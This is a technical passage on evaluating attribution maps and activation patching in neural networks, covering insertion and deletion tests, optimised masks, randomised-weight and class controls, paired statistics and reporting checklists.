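Meng and colleagues also applied integrated gradients to the hidden states. The resulting maps were scattered and did not show the importance of the last subject token or the role of the middle MLP layers. This is weak evidence against integrated gradients, because they judged a few examples by eye and plotted the length of each state's vector of scores, when the sum of its components would have been fairer. Completeness applies to the sum of the scores. If a state has two components that contribute 5 and −5, its net contribution is zero, but its vector has a length of about 7.

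### The right output through an unused route

Meng and colleagues supported their account by editing the weights of one middle MLP layer so that the model gave a new answer about a subject. However, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits also work in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. One explanation, from Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), is that an edit or patch can activate a dormant route through the layer.

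They show how this happens when researchers patch a direction in activation space instead of a whole component. Suppose a component has two activations. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but raising it to 1 would change the answer. Patching either activation from A into B has no effect on the answer. Patching along the diagonal between them changes both by the same amount, so B's activations go from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This changes the answer through the second activation, which the model uses on neither prompt.

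### A map optimised for insertion

Input maps can also score highly through computation the model doesn't usually use. Zhang and McMillan built a map for each image by directly optimising the insertion test. Their program learns five soft masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image, and each mask sits inside the next larger one. It adjusts each mask for 100 steps to raise the score of the class the model predicts for the intact image. The map is the average of the five masks.

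On ImageNet photographs, these maps had average insertion scores of 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet50, far above the 0.487 and 0.566 of the best standard methods. The maps had the worst deletion scores in the comparison, and they consisted of small fragments.

Adding the term $0.5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1 - x_2)$ to the four-feature model shows how a ranking can get an undeserved insertion score. The term is 0 when all the features are present and when all are absent, so the model's output for the full input is still 0.9. But if insertion starts with $x_3$, the term adds 0.5 and the output reaches 0.9 in one step. An optimiser would therefore put $x_3$ first, although $x_3$ normally contributes only 0.3.

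### Removing the channels behind the clean prediction

To find out whether the optimised maps depended on the model's usual computation, Zhang and McMillan first identified the channels, or feature maps, that supported the prediction for the intact image. In the last block of convolutional layers, they set each channel to zero in turn and removed the one whose loss lowered the class's probability most. They repeated this until the probability had fallen to half its original value or less. They then reran the insertion test with all the selected channels set to zero throughout. If $A(M)$ is the ordinary insertion score of map $M$, and $A_{-S}(M)$ is its score without the selected channels $S$, the ratio is

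$$\rho(M) = \frac{A_{-S}(M)}{A(M)}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the score hardly depends on the channels behind the clean prediction. In the modified four-feature model, removing the middle term, $0.5\cdot\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.4. This is less than half the original output, so $S$ contains only this term.

| Insertion order | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps | Same, without the middle term | $\rho$ |
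|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3, x_4, x_1, x_2$ | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.54/0.74 = 0.73 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4$ | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.28/0.68 = 0.41 |

The contrast was similar on the real networks. The optimised maps kept 79% of their insertion score on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50, while the comparison methods in the main table, including Grad-CAM and RISE, kept between 36% and 46%.

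As a control, Zhang and McMillan removed the same number of randomly chosen channels from VGG16. Every method then kept 99% to 100% of its score, so the number of missing channels can't explain the drop.

Even when the ratio is high, some of the remaining score could come from channels that supported the clean prediction too weakly to be selected, rather than from channels that were idle on the intact image. But when Zhang and McMillan continued removing channels until the probability had fallen to a quarter, the optimised maps kept 73% of their score on VGG16, compared with 21% to 28% for the other methods they tested this way. Weakly supporting channels are therefore unlikely to account for most of the gap.

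A low ratio is not a sign of a good map either. Integrated gradients had ratios of 0.36 and 0.34, among the lowest for the two networks, but also the worst insertion scores.

Zhang and McMillan also compared the activations during insertion with those on the intact image. In the last block of VGG16, the mean squared difference was 3.6 for the optimised maps and 1.2 for integrated gradients. But by cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the activations, integrated gradients was further from the intact image (0.26, against 0.34 for the optimised maps). Distance from the clean activations therefore doesn't reliably distinguish a map that exploits computation the model doesn't normally use from one that just produces odd-looking images.

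### Getting a class from a black image

In another test, Zhang and McMillan removed all the evidence by replacing the photograph with an all-black image. They then optimised a separate mask towards each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the model did not already predict for that image. A trial counted as a failure if the model's top prediction became the requested class. The failure rate was 94.7% for VGG16 and 97.1% for ResNet50.

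A mask can do this because the replacement value is grey, not black. The mask can draw a pattern by mixing grey and black in different proportions. The optimiser finds a pattern that the network classifies as the requested class, so the class evidence comes from the mask rather than the image.

Zhang and McMillan credit this check to Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. In one of that paper's examples, an optimised explanation made VGG16 identify a limousine in a photograph of an agama lizard. Wagner and colleagues prevented this by letting a neuron activate only if the original photograph also activated it.

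### Filtering the gradient

Zhang and McMillan's own remedy, ClipGrad, is a filter on the gradients that the optimiser uses. Let $h$ be a neuron's activation on the intact image, $\tilde h$ its activation on the masked image, and $\gamma$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $\tilde h$. The optimiser lowers the loss, so a negative gradient raises the activation and a positive one lowers it. The strict version of the filter, value matching, blocks any change that would take the activation further from its clean value:

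$$\tilde\gamma = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \gamma \le 0 \text{ and } \tilde h > h, \text{ or } \gamma > 0 \text{ and } \tilde h \le h \\ \gamma & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the clean value is 2 and the current value is 2.5, the filter blocks an increase but allows a decrease. A looser version, inactivated binary matching, only stops neurons that were inactive on the intact image from becoming more active. A third version, activated value matching, only stops activations from falling further below their clean values. The table gives results for VGG16, then ResNet50.

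| Filter | Insertion | Deletion | $\rho$ | Black-image failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729, 0.849 | 0.185, 0.207 | 0.793, 0.822 | 94.7%, 97.1% |
| Value matching | 0.512, 0.590 | 0.117, 0.121 | 0.360, 0.422 | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Inactivated binary matching | 0.566, 0.626 | 0.081, 0.093 | 0.423, 0.458 | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Activated value matching | 0.557, 0.601 | 0.080, 0.113 | 0.424, 0.413 | 95.2%, 0.1% |

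Value matching lowers the insertion score by 0.22 on VGG16 and 0.26 on ResNet50, and the looser version lowers it by 0.16 and 0.22 respectively. Much of the original lead in insertion therefore seems to have come from routes the model does not normally use. Both versions still beat the best standard methods on insertion, and both improve deletion, which the program never optimised.

The last row shows why one internal test isn't enough. On VGG16, activated value matching has about the same ratio as the other filtered maps, but it can produce almost any class from a black image. This filter lets activations rise without limit, and in a network with no shortcuts between layers, these increases may build up from layer to layer.

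The evidence is weaker for a vision transformer. On DeiT-Small, which has no comparable channels, Zhang and McMillan removed the patch tokens that supported the clean prediction. The optimised maps kept 45% of their insertion score without filtering and 40% with strict filtering, but two established methods, AttnLRP and SLOC, kept 47% and 46%. The black-image test still clearly separated the two optimised versions, with failure rates of 99.5% without filtering and 0.1% with strict filtering.

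The ratio has no pass threshold and is noisy for a single image. The confidence intervals that Zhang and McMillan report for 3,000 images imply a standard deviation across images of about 0.2 for Grad-CAM and 0.25 for the unfiltered maps on VGG16. A single map with a ratio of 0.6 could easily be either a Grad-CAM map or an unfiltered one.

### Alternatives to zeroing

Setting channels to zero can also put the network into a state that no image would produce. Zhang and McMillan tried average activations instead, but some ratios then exceeded 1, possibly because the averages added evidence of their own. They did not test activation patching.

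Patching can also produce unnatural states. For example, noising one branch of the four-feature model raised its output to 1.4. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call a departure from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect later layers and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden route.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested ways to tell whether a successful patch works through the model's usual computation or through another route. They planted extra routes in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off showed which successful patches depended on them. The distance between the patched activation and its nearest natural neighbours predicted this dependence poorly. On a task about gendered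 pronouns, its AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, so patches that worked through a planted route tended to be closer to natural activations than other successful patches were.

A test on the later layers did better. Liu and Chen limit each later neuron to the range it has on normal prompts with the same answer, then measure how much of the logit difference disappears. The test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. The AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

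Optimisation again caused most of the trouble. Liu and Chen trained a search for the best direction to patch on the pronoun task. When a planted route pushed individual neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the search's successes depended mainly on that route. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied heavily on out-of-range neurons, though this check would miss unusual combinations. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), an image study, describes a related problem with pruning. Methods that searched for the 10% of neurons needed to preserve an output selected some that had been inactive on the original image. Rerouting is therefore a greater concern for maps optimised against the model's output than for Grad-CAM or integrated gradients.

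### A combined procedure for one map

The steps below are for an image classifier. Some come from published work, and the rest are suggestions that still need testing on models with a known mechanism.

1. Run the insertion and deletion tests, with random rankings as a control. This is established practice.
2. Try to obtain the target class from a black image. Zhang and McMillan did this by optimising a new mask, which only suits methods that optimise one. An untested version for other methods is to apply the finished map's masks to a black image, with grey as the replacement value, and check that the probability of the class stays low.
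3. Remove the channels that support the clean prediction, rerun the insertion test and compute $\rho$, with random channels as a control. Zhang and McMillan did this too. Because the ratio has no pass mark, compare it with the ratios of several standard methods on the same image.
4. Repeat step 3, but give the selected channels the values they take on the fully masked image instead of zero. This use of activation patching is an untested suggestion. If the two ratios differ widely, the result depends on the choice of ablation.
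5. Restore the selected channels and rerun the insertion test with every channel capped at the highest value it reaches on intact images of the predicted class. Liu and Chen have tried a similar limit on patches in language models, but its use on insertion curves is a suggestion. The cap should not raise low activations, because that could add evidence for the class.

In the modified four-feature model, the added term is 0 on the intact input, so step 5 holds it at 0. The order that starts with $x_3$ then scores 0.54 instead of 0.74. The order that starts with $x_1$ still scores 0.68, so it is now the better of the two.

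An untested equivalent for text models is to replace the top-ranked tokens with matched words, then restore the clean activations of components that patching has already linked to the task. If the output recovers, the tokens probably act through those components.

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis et al., 2026) works in the opposite direction, from internal components to the input. It scores internal features of Gemma 3, a model that takes images and text, adds up the scores for each image patch, and removes the ten highest-ranked patches. In its examples, this lowered the probability of words that described the picture. It had almost no effect when the question was "What is 20 + 30?" and the picture was irrelevant. The arithmetic question is a good control, but removing ten random patches from the described pictures would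 also show how much of the drop depends on the ranking.

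## Controls, error bars and what to report

A high score is evidence for a map only if maps without the relevant information score lower. Each control below removes one kind of information, such as the model's weights or the class in question, and leaves the rest of the test unchanged.

### Maps that ignore the model

Comparison with a random ranking detects scores that come from the removal procedure itself, for example because scattered holes lower the output wherever they fall. The random ranking should have the same patch size and smoothness as the map under test, since both affect the score.

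A centre map, which favours the middle of the frame, helps show whether a method's score could come from where objects usually appear. Trędowicz and colleagues also used a centre map when they compared attribution maps with boxes people had drawn around hands and objects in videos. The highest-scoring point of the centre map was inside a box in 70% of frames. Integrated gradients also reached 70% and Layer-CAM reached 66%, so this test gives no reason to prefer either method to the centre map.

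Attribution maps for videos can have a similar bias in time. The VideoMamba network in these tests processes the frames in both directions, and the classifier uses a position next to the first frame. On a dataset of human actions, Layer-CAM's scores peaked at the first of 16 frames in 87% of clips, compared with 6% by chance. For MambaLRP, a version of relevance propagation for this type of network, the figure was 67%. MambaLRP also gave early frames higher scores when the video was pure noise, so the content of the clips can't explain the bias. The maps may still be correct if the network itself relies more on early frames. A deletion test that removes frames from first to last would help to show whether it does.

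Another useful but less common control is the attribution map of a different image. It has all the method's systematic biases, including those in texture and position, but no information about the image under test.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a control that keeps the image and changes the model. They computed a map, replaced the network's weights with random ones, and measured how similar the new map was to the original. They randomized the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, and also randomized each layer separately while leaving the others trained. If the map stays the same, it can't be used to find out what the network has learned.

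Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, while guided backpropagation maps barely did. The guided maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the similarity measure. After randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps and the rank correlation of absolute scores remained high, but the correlation of signed scores fell to about zero. Both methods multiply by the input, which can produce this pattern even when the scores are otherwise unrelated. Suppose a white digit covers 20% of an image and the rest is black, with a value of zero. With a reference of zero, every background pixel scores zero whatever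 the weights are. If the digit's scores are random in both maps, the rank correlation of absolute scores is still about 0.98, because the digit outranks the background in both. If half of the digit's scores are negative, the signed correlation averages zero. The comparison should therefore use signed scores or leave out pixels that equal the reference.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result also depends on the task. In a picture that contains only a digit, a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and so might a correct map for a random one. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained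 one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise warns that a failure may reflect the structure of the network and the task.

This objection shows that one failure does not rule out a method for every model and task, but it matters less to someone working with a particular model and task. If the map hardly changes when that model loses everything it learned, the map is not evidence of what the model learned, even if it highlights the right object. Passing the test is also only weak evidence that a map reflects what the model learned, because a map of random numbers drawn afresh for each model would pass.

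### Changing the target class

The next control keeps the image and the model but computes the map for another class. It detects maps that show where something is in the picture without showing what supports the prediction. The table gives the correlations with the original map that Trędowicz and colleagues found for one network on the Something-Something dataset. The column for randomised weights uses absolute values. READ is their own method.

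| Map | Randomised weights | Second most likely class | Random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-CAM | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.32 | – |
| MambaLRP | 0.05 | 0.70 | −0.09 |
| READ | 0.06 | 0.45 | −0.03 |

All four methods pass the weight test easily, but they differ widely on the class test. Results on the class test also depend on which other class is used for comparison. MambaLRP's map for the most likely class looks almost unrelated to its map for a random class, but not to its map for the second most likely class. The two most likely classes often share evidence, such as a hand lifting an object, so some similarity between their maps may be correct. Layer-CAM's correlation of 0.70 with the map for a random class is harder to defend.

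A more direct check is to delete features in the order given by one class's map and record the scores of both classes. If the map is specific to that class, the class's score should fall more than when features are deleted in the order given by the other class's map.

### Untrained networks as a statistical baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes turning comparisons with random networks into formal hypothesis tests. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of locations tested. The paper collects similar cases from AI, in which attribution maps, circuits and other explanations looked plausible even though the network had random weights.

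The paper's experiments use probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, a language model, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Without this second comparison, the results would have suggested that BERT had learned something in training that random layers also preserve.

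To run the test, a researcher computes the same statistic $T$ for the real model and for $B$ randomised ones. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 randomised models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

For attribution maps, the paper suggests that $T$ could be the correlation between a map's scores and the measured effects of changing the features. A perfect map can fail this test. In a linear model with a reference of zero, gradient times input equals the effect of removing each feature, whatever the weights. The correlation is then 1 for the trained model and for every random one, so the p-value is 1. A good method should explain a random network correctly too. To test whether a map is specific to the trained model, it makes more sense to score the maps from the randomised models on the trained one.

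The same formula works for random rankings. On a very small input, even the best map may not reach significance. In the four-feature model, 2 of the 24 possible orders achieve the best deletion score, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/24, or about 0.083.

### Testing the scores themselves

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined whether deletion scores are consistent enough to rank methods. They tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels. To measure how consistently a score ranked the methods from image to image, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

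$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones average 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which had raised it by coming out consistently low.

A low alpha means that the method with the best average may well score worse than another on the next image, which matters to someone who has to interpret a single map. It does not invalidate the average difference between two methods, and with 10,000 images the averages were very precise.

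The order of removal also changed which method scored best. With the average colour as the replacement, gradient times input was best when the top-ranked pixels were removed first and worst when the bottom-ranked pixels were removed first. The edge detector, which doesn't use the model, was among the best when the bottom-ranked pixels were removed first. This is because it gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little of the information that identifies the object.

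For SHAP, the scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A high score is good in one test and bad in the other, so SHAP often did well in one test on the same images where it did badly in the other. This is probably because some predictions are fragile and change when almost any pixels are removed. Subtracting the score of random rankings on the same image would remove much of this effect.

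Gevaert and colleagues extended the analysis to 14 attribution methods and eight datasets. Most of their measures correlated only weakly with one another, so a high score on one is weak evidence of a high score on another. Some results also reversed between datasets. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several reference images and therefore takes longer, beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most measures. But DeepLIFT beat DeepSHAP on most images of handwritten digits by almost every measure. The networks also differed, so we can't attribute the reversal to the data alone. A ranking from ImageNet is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method for another model and dataset.

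Gevaert and colleagues recommend a pilot study to choose the measures. In their example, they ran every measure on 64 images, dropped those with an alpha below 0.3, and kept only one from each group of strongly correlated measures. This saves computation, but it selects measures for consistency, and a consistent measure can still be wrong. Scoring an edge detector and a centre map in the pilot would expose some of these faulty measures.

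### Stability where the prediction is unchanged

Stability tests alter the input slightly and measure how much the map changes. If the alteration also changes the prediction, the map should change, because it now explains a different output. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore compares maps only when the model's top class stays the same. The alterations are rotation, shifting, brightening, noise and JPEG compression. The suite's score averages local structural similarity, rank correlation, and overlap between the maps' 100 highest attribution scores.

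They also report the share of images that pass this filter, which is good practice because a stability score based on only a few images may not represent the rest. The case for filtering does not depend on the reported shares, but they are inconsistent. The breakdown by type of alteration implies that no dataset could average more than 41%, yet the breakdown by dataset gives 63% for ImageNet.

A filter that only requires the top class to stay the same may be too loose. The probability of that class can still fall from 0.99 to 0.40, and the map may change for that reason. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention limiting the change in confidence as a stricter option.

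Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's finding that maps are least stable under rotation and shifting needs more caution. As they define the scores, they compare the maps without realigning them, so a correct map can look unstable. Suppose a correct map marks a 10 × 10 pixel block on an object. If the image shifts by 20 pixels, the correct map moves with the object, and the two sets of 100 top pixels no longer overlap. The lack of realignment may also favour Grad-CAM, which had the highest stability, because a small shift changes a broad, smooth map less. Applying the reverse shift or rotation to the second map before comparing would remove the problem.

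Even a perfect stability score would not show that a map is faithful, since a centre map never changes.

### Comparing two methods on the same inputs

Scores vary so much between images that averaging each method's scores separately can hide a consistent difference between methods. The invented numbers below are insertion scores minus deletion scores for two methods on the same eight images.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
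|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.400 |
| Method B | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.358 |
| Difference | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.043 |

The scores within each row have a standard deviation of more than 0.2, while the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.029. For $n$ images with a mean difference $\bar d$ and a standard deviation $s_d$, the 95% confidence interval is

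$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t$ is 2.365 for eight images. The interval runs from 0.018 to 0.067, which excludes zero. Treating the rows as scores from two unrelated sets of images gives an interval from −0.19 to 0.27, which would suggest that the data can't separate the methods.

Pairing also requires fewer images. With the same amount of variation, estimating the difference to within 0.01 would take about 33 images with pairing and about 3,600 per method without it.

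This interval assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed, which can't be confirmed from eight images. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Gevaert and colleagues recommend, doesn't need that assumption. It ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. Here the only negative difference is the smallest. If positive and negative signs were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur in 4 of the 256 possible combinations of signs, which gives a p-value of 0.016.

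With more images, one can instead use the bootstrap, which means drawing the same number of images at random with replacement, recomputing the mean difference, repeating this thousands of times, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The resampled units should be independent. For example, Vig and colleagues' 2,873 prompts on gender bias came from only 17 templates, so resampling single prompts could make the interval too narrow, and resampling whole templates would be safer.

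Gevaert and colleagues also report the share of images on which one method outperforms another, which is 7 out of 8 here. This helps to distinguish a small, reliable advantage from an average produced by a few extreme images.

#### Many comparisons

Comparing every pair of 14 methods takes 91 tests. If the methods didn't really differ, about 4.6 of those tests would still give a p-value below 0.05 on average. Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 0.05. It sorts the $m$ p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. The p-value of 0.016 from the example passes if it is the smallest of three (the limit is 0.0167) but fails if it is the smallest of four (0.0125). The count $m$ has to include comparisons that the researcher ran but left out of the paper.

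Trędowicz and colleagues compared READ and MambaLRP clip by clip, using paired Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction, and found differences between them. A separate test of the two methods' average ranks over 18 combinations of dataset, type of region and way of removing it did not detect a difference. These results are compatible, because one method can be better on a given set of clips without being better across settings. Trędowicz and colleagues also point out that the 18 settings are not independent, since many of them use the same clips.

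A confidence interval computed over images covers only the variation between images. To claim that a method works well for an architecture, a researcher needs to train several copies of the model and repeat the comparison on each.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| The deletion score is good but the insertion score is poor | Scattered pixels damage the image, or the map spreads its top scores over redundant features |
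| A centre map or another image's map does as well | Objects are usually in the same place, or the method favours certain positions |
| The map survives randomised weights | The map follows edges or input values, or any network would highlight the same object |
| The map is the same for every class | The method finds objects without separating their classes, or the classes share evidence |
| Integrated gradients scores do not add up to the change in output | The program used too few steps, or the map and the check use different outputs |
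| Noising has no effect but denoising has a large one | Other components are redundant with this one |
| The gradient estimate is near zero but patching has a large effect | The function is flat at the starting point, or opposing effects nearly cancel |
| The winner changes with the replacement value | One replacement adds evidence or leaves too much behind |
| One method has a much better average but wins on only half of the inputs | A few extreme inputs dominate the average |

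### A protocol

The steps below combine the advice of Gevaert and colleagues and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* with the tests and controls above.

1. Write down the claim, the model output it concerns and the kind of input it covers before looking at any maps.
2. Fix the feature size and reference value. Increase the number of steps or samples until the map stops changing.
3. Run a pilot on separate inputs to choose the tests and estimate how many inputs the comparison needs.
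4. Run insertion and deletion with at least two replacement values. Put every control through the same code: random rankings, a centre map, another image's map, and maps for randomised weights and another class.
5. Measure stability on inputs whose prediction stays the same, and realign the maps first if the image moved.
6. If the claim concerns internal components, patch them in both directions with matched inputs and compare a sample of any gradient estimates with measured effects. For maps optimised against the output, add the black-image test.
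7. Try the method on a model with a known mechanism, preferably one with the same architecture.
8. Compare methods on the same inputs, calculate intervals for the differences and correct for every comparison. Repeat the study on other datasets and trained copies if the claim is meant to cover them.

Not every claim needs every step. Someone who only wants to know which words control a classifier's answer can skip step 6.

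### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attribution maps. They want authors to state the choices that define a map: what counts as an absent feature, the reference value, the path between the reference and the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. Most methods involve only some of these choices. Their survey covers input attribution, so the list below adds the details readers need to interpret patching experiments.

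- The output score, such as a logit, a probability or a difference between two logits, and the class or token it belongs to.
- The feature size, and how pixel or token scores became scores for larger regions.
- The attribution method's reference value, path and number of steps or samples.
- The replacement value in the deletion and insertion tests, which may differ from the method's reference, and the number of features removed at each step.
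- The counterfactual pairs, with examples, and the property that differs within each pair.
- The patch direction, including which input the model was processing and which one supplied the activation.
- The score of every control, next to the score of the map.
- The number of independent inputs, the variation between them, the intervals for paired differences and the number of comparisons.
- Any inputs left out, and why. Trędowicz and colleagues, for example, could retrieve only 2,939 of the 10,526 videos in one dataset, and they warn that their results are not comparable with those for the full test set.
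- Any other explanations that did equally well.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the last item with a model in which two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with $A$ alone, $B$ alone or both reproduces every output, so all three get the same ordinary faithfulness score, and the paper recommends reporting all of them. Further interventions can narrow the choice. When the input is 0, setting $A$ to 1 makes the model output 1, but the circuit with only $B$ still outputs 0, which rules it out. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only $A$.
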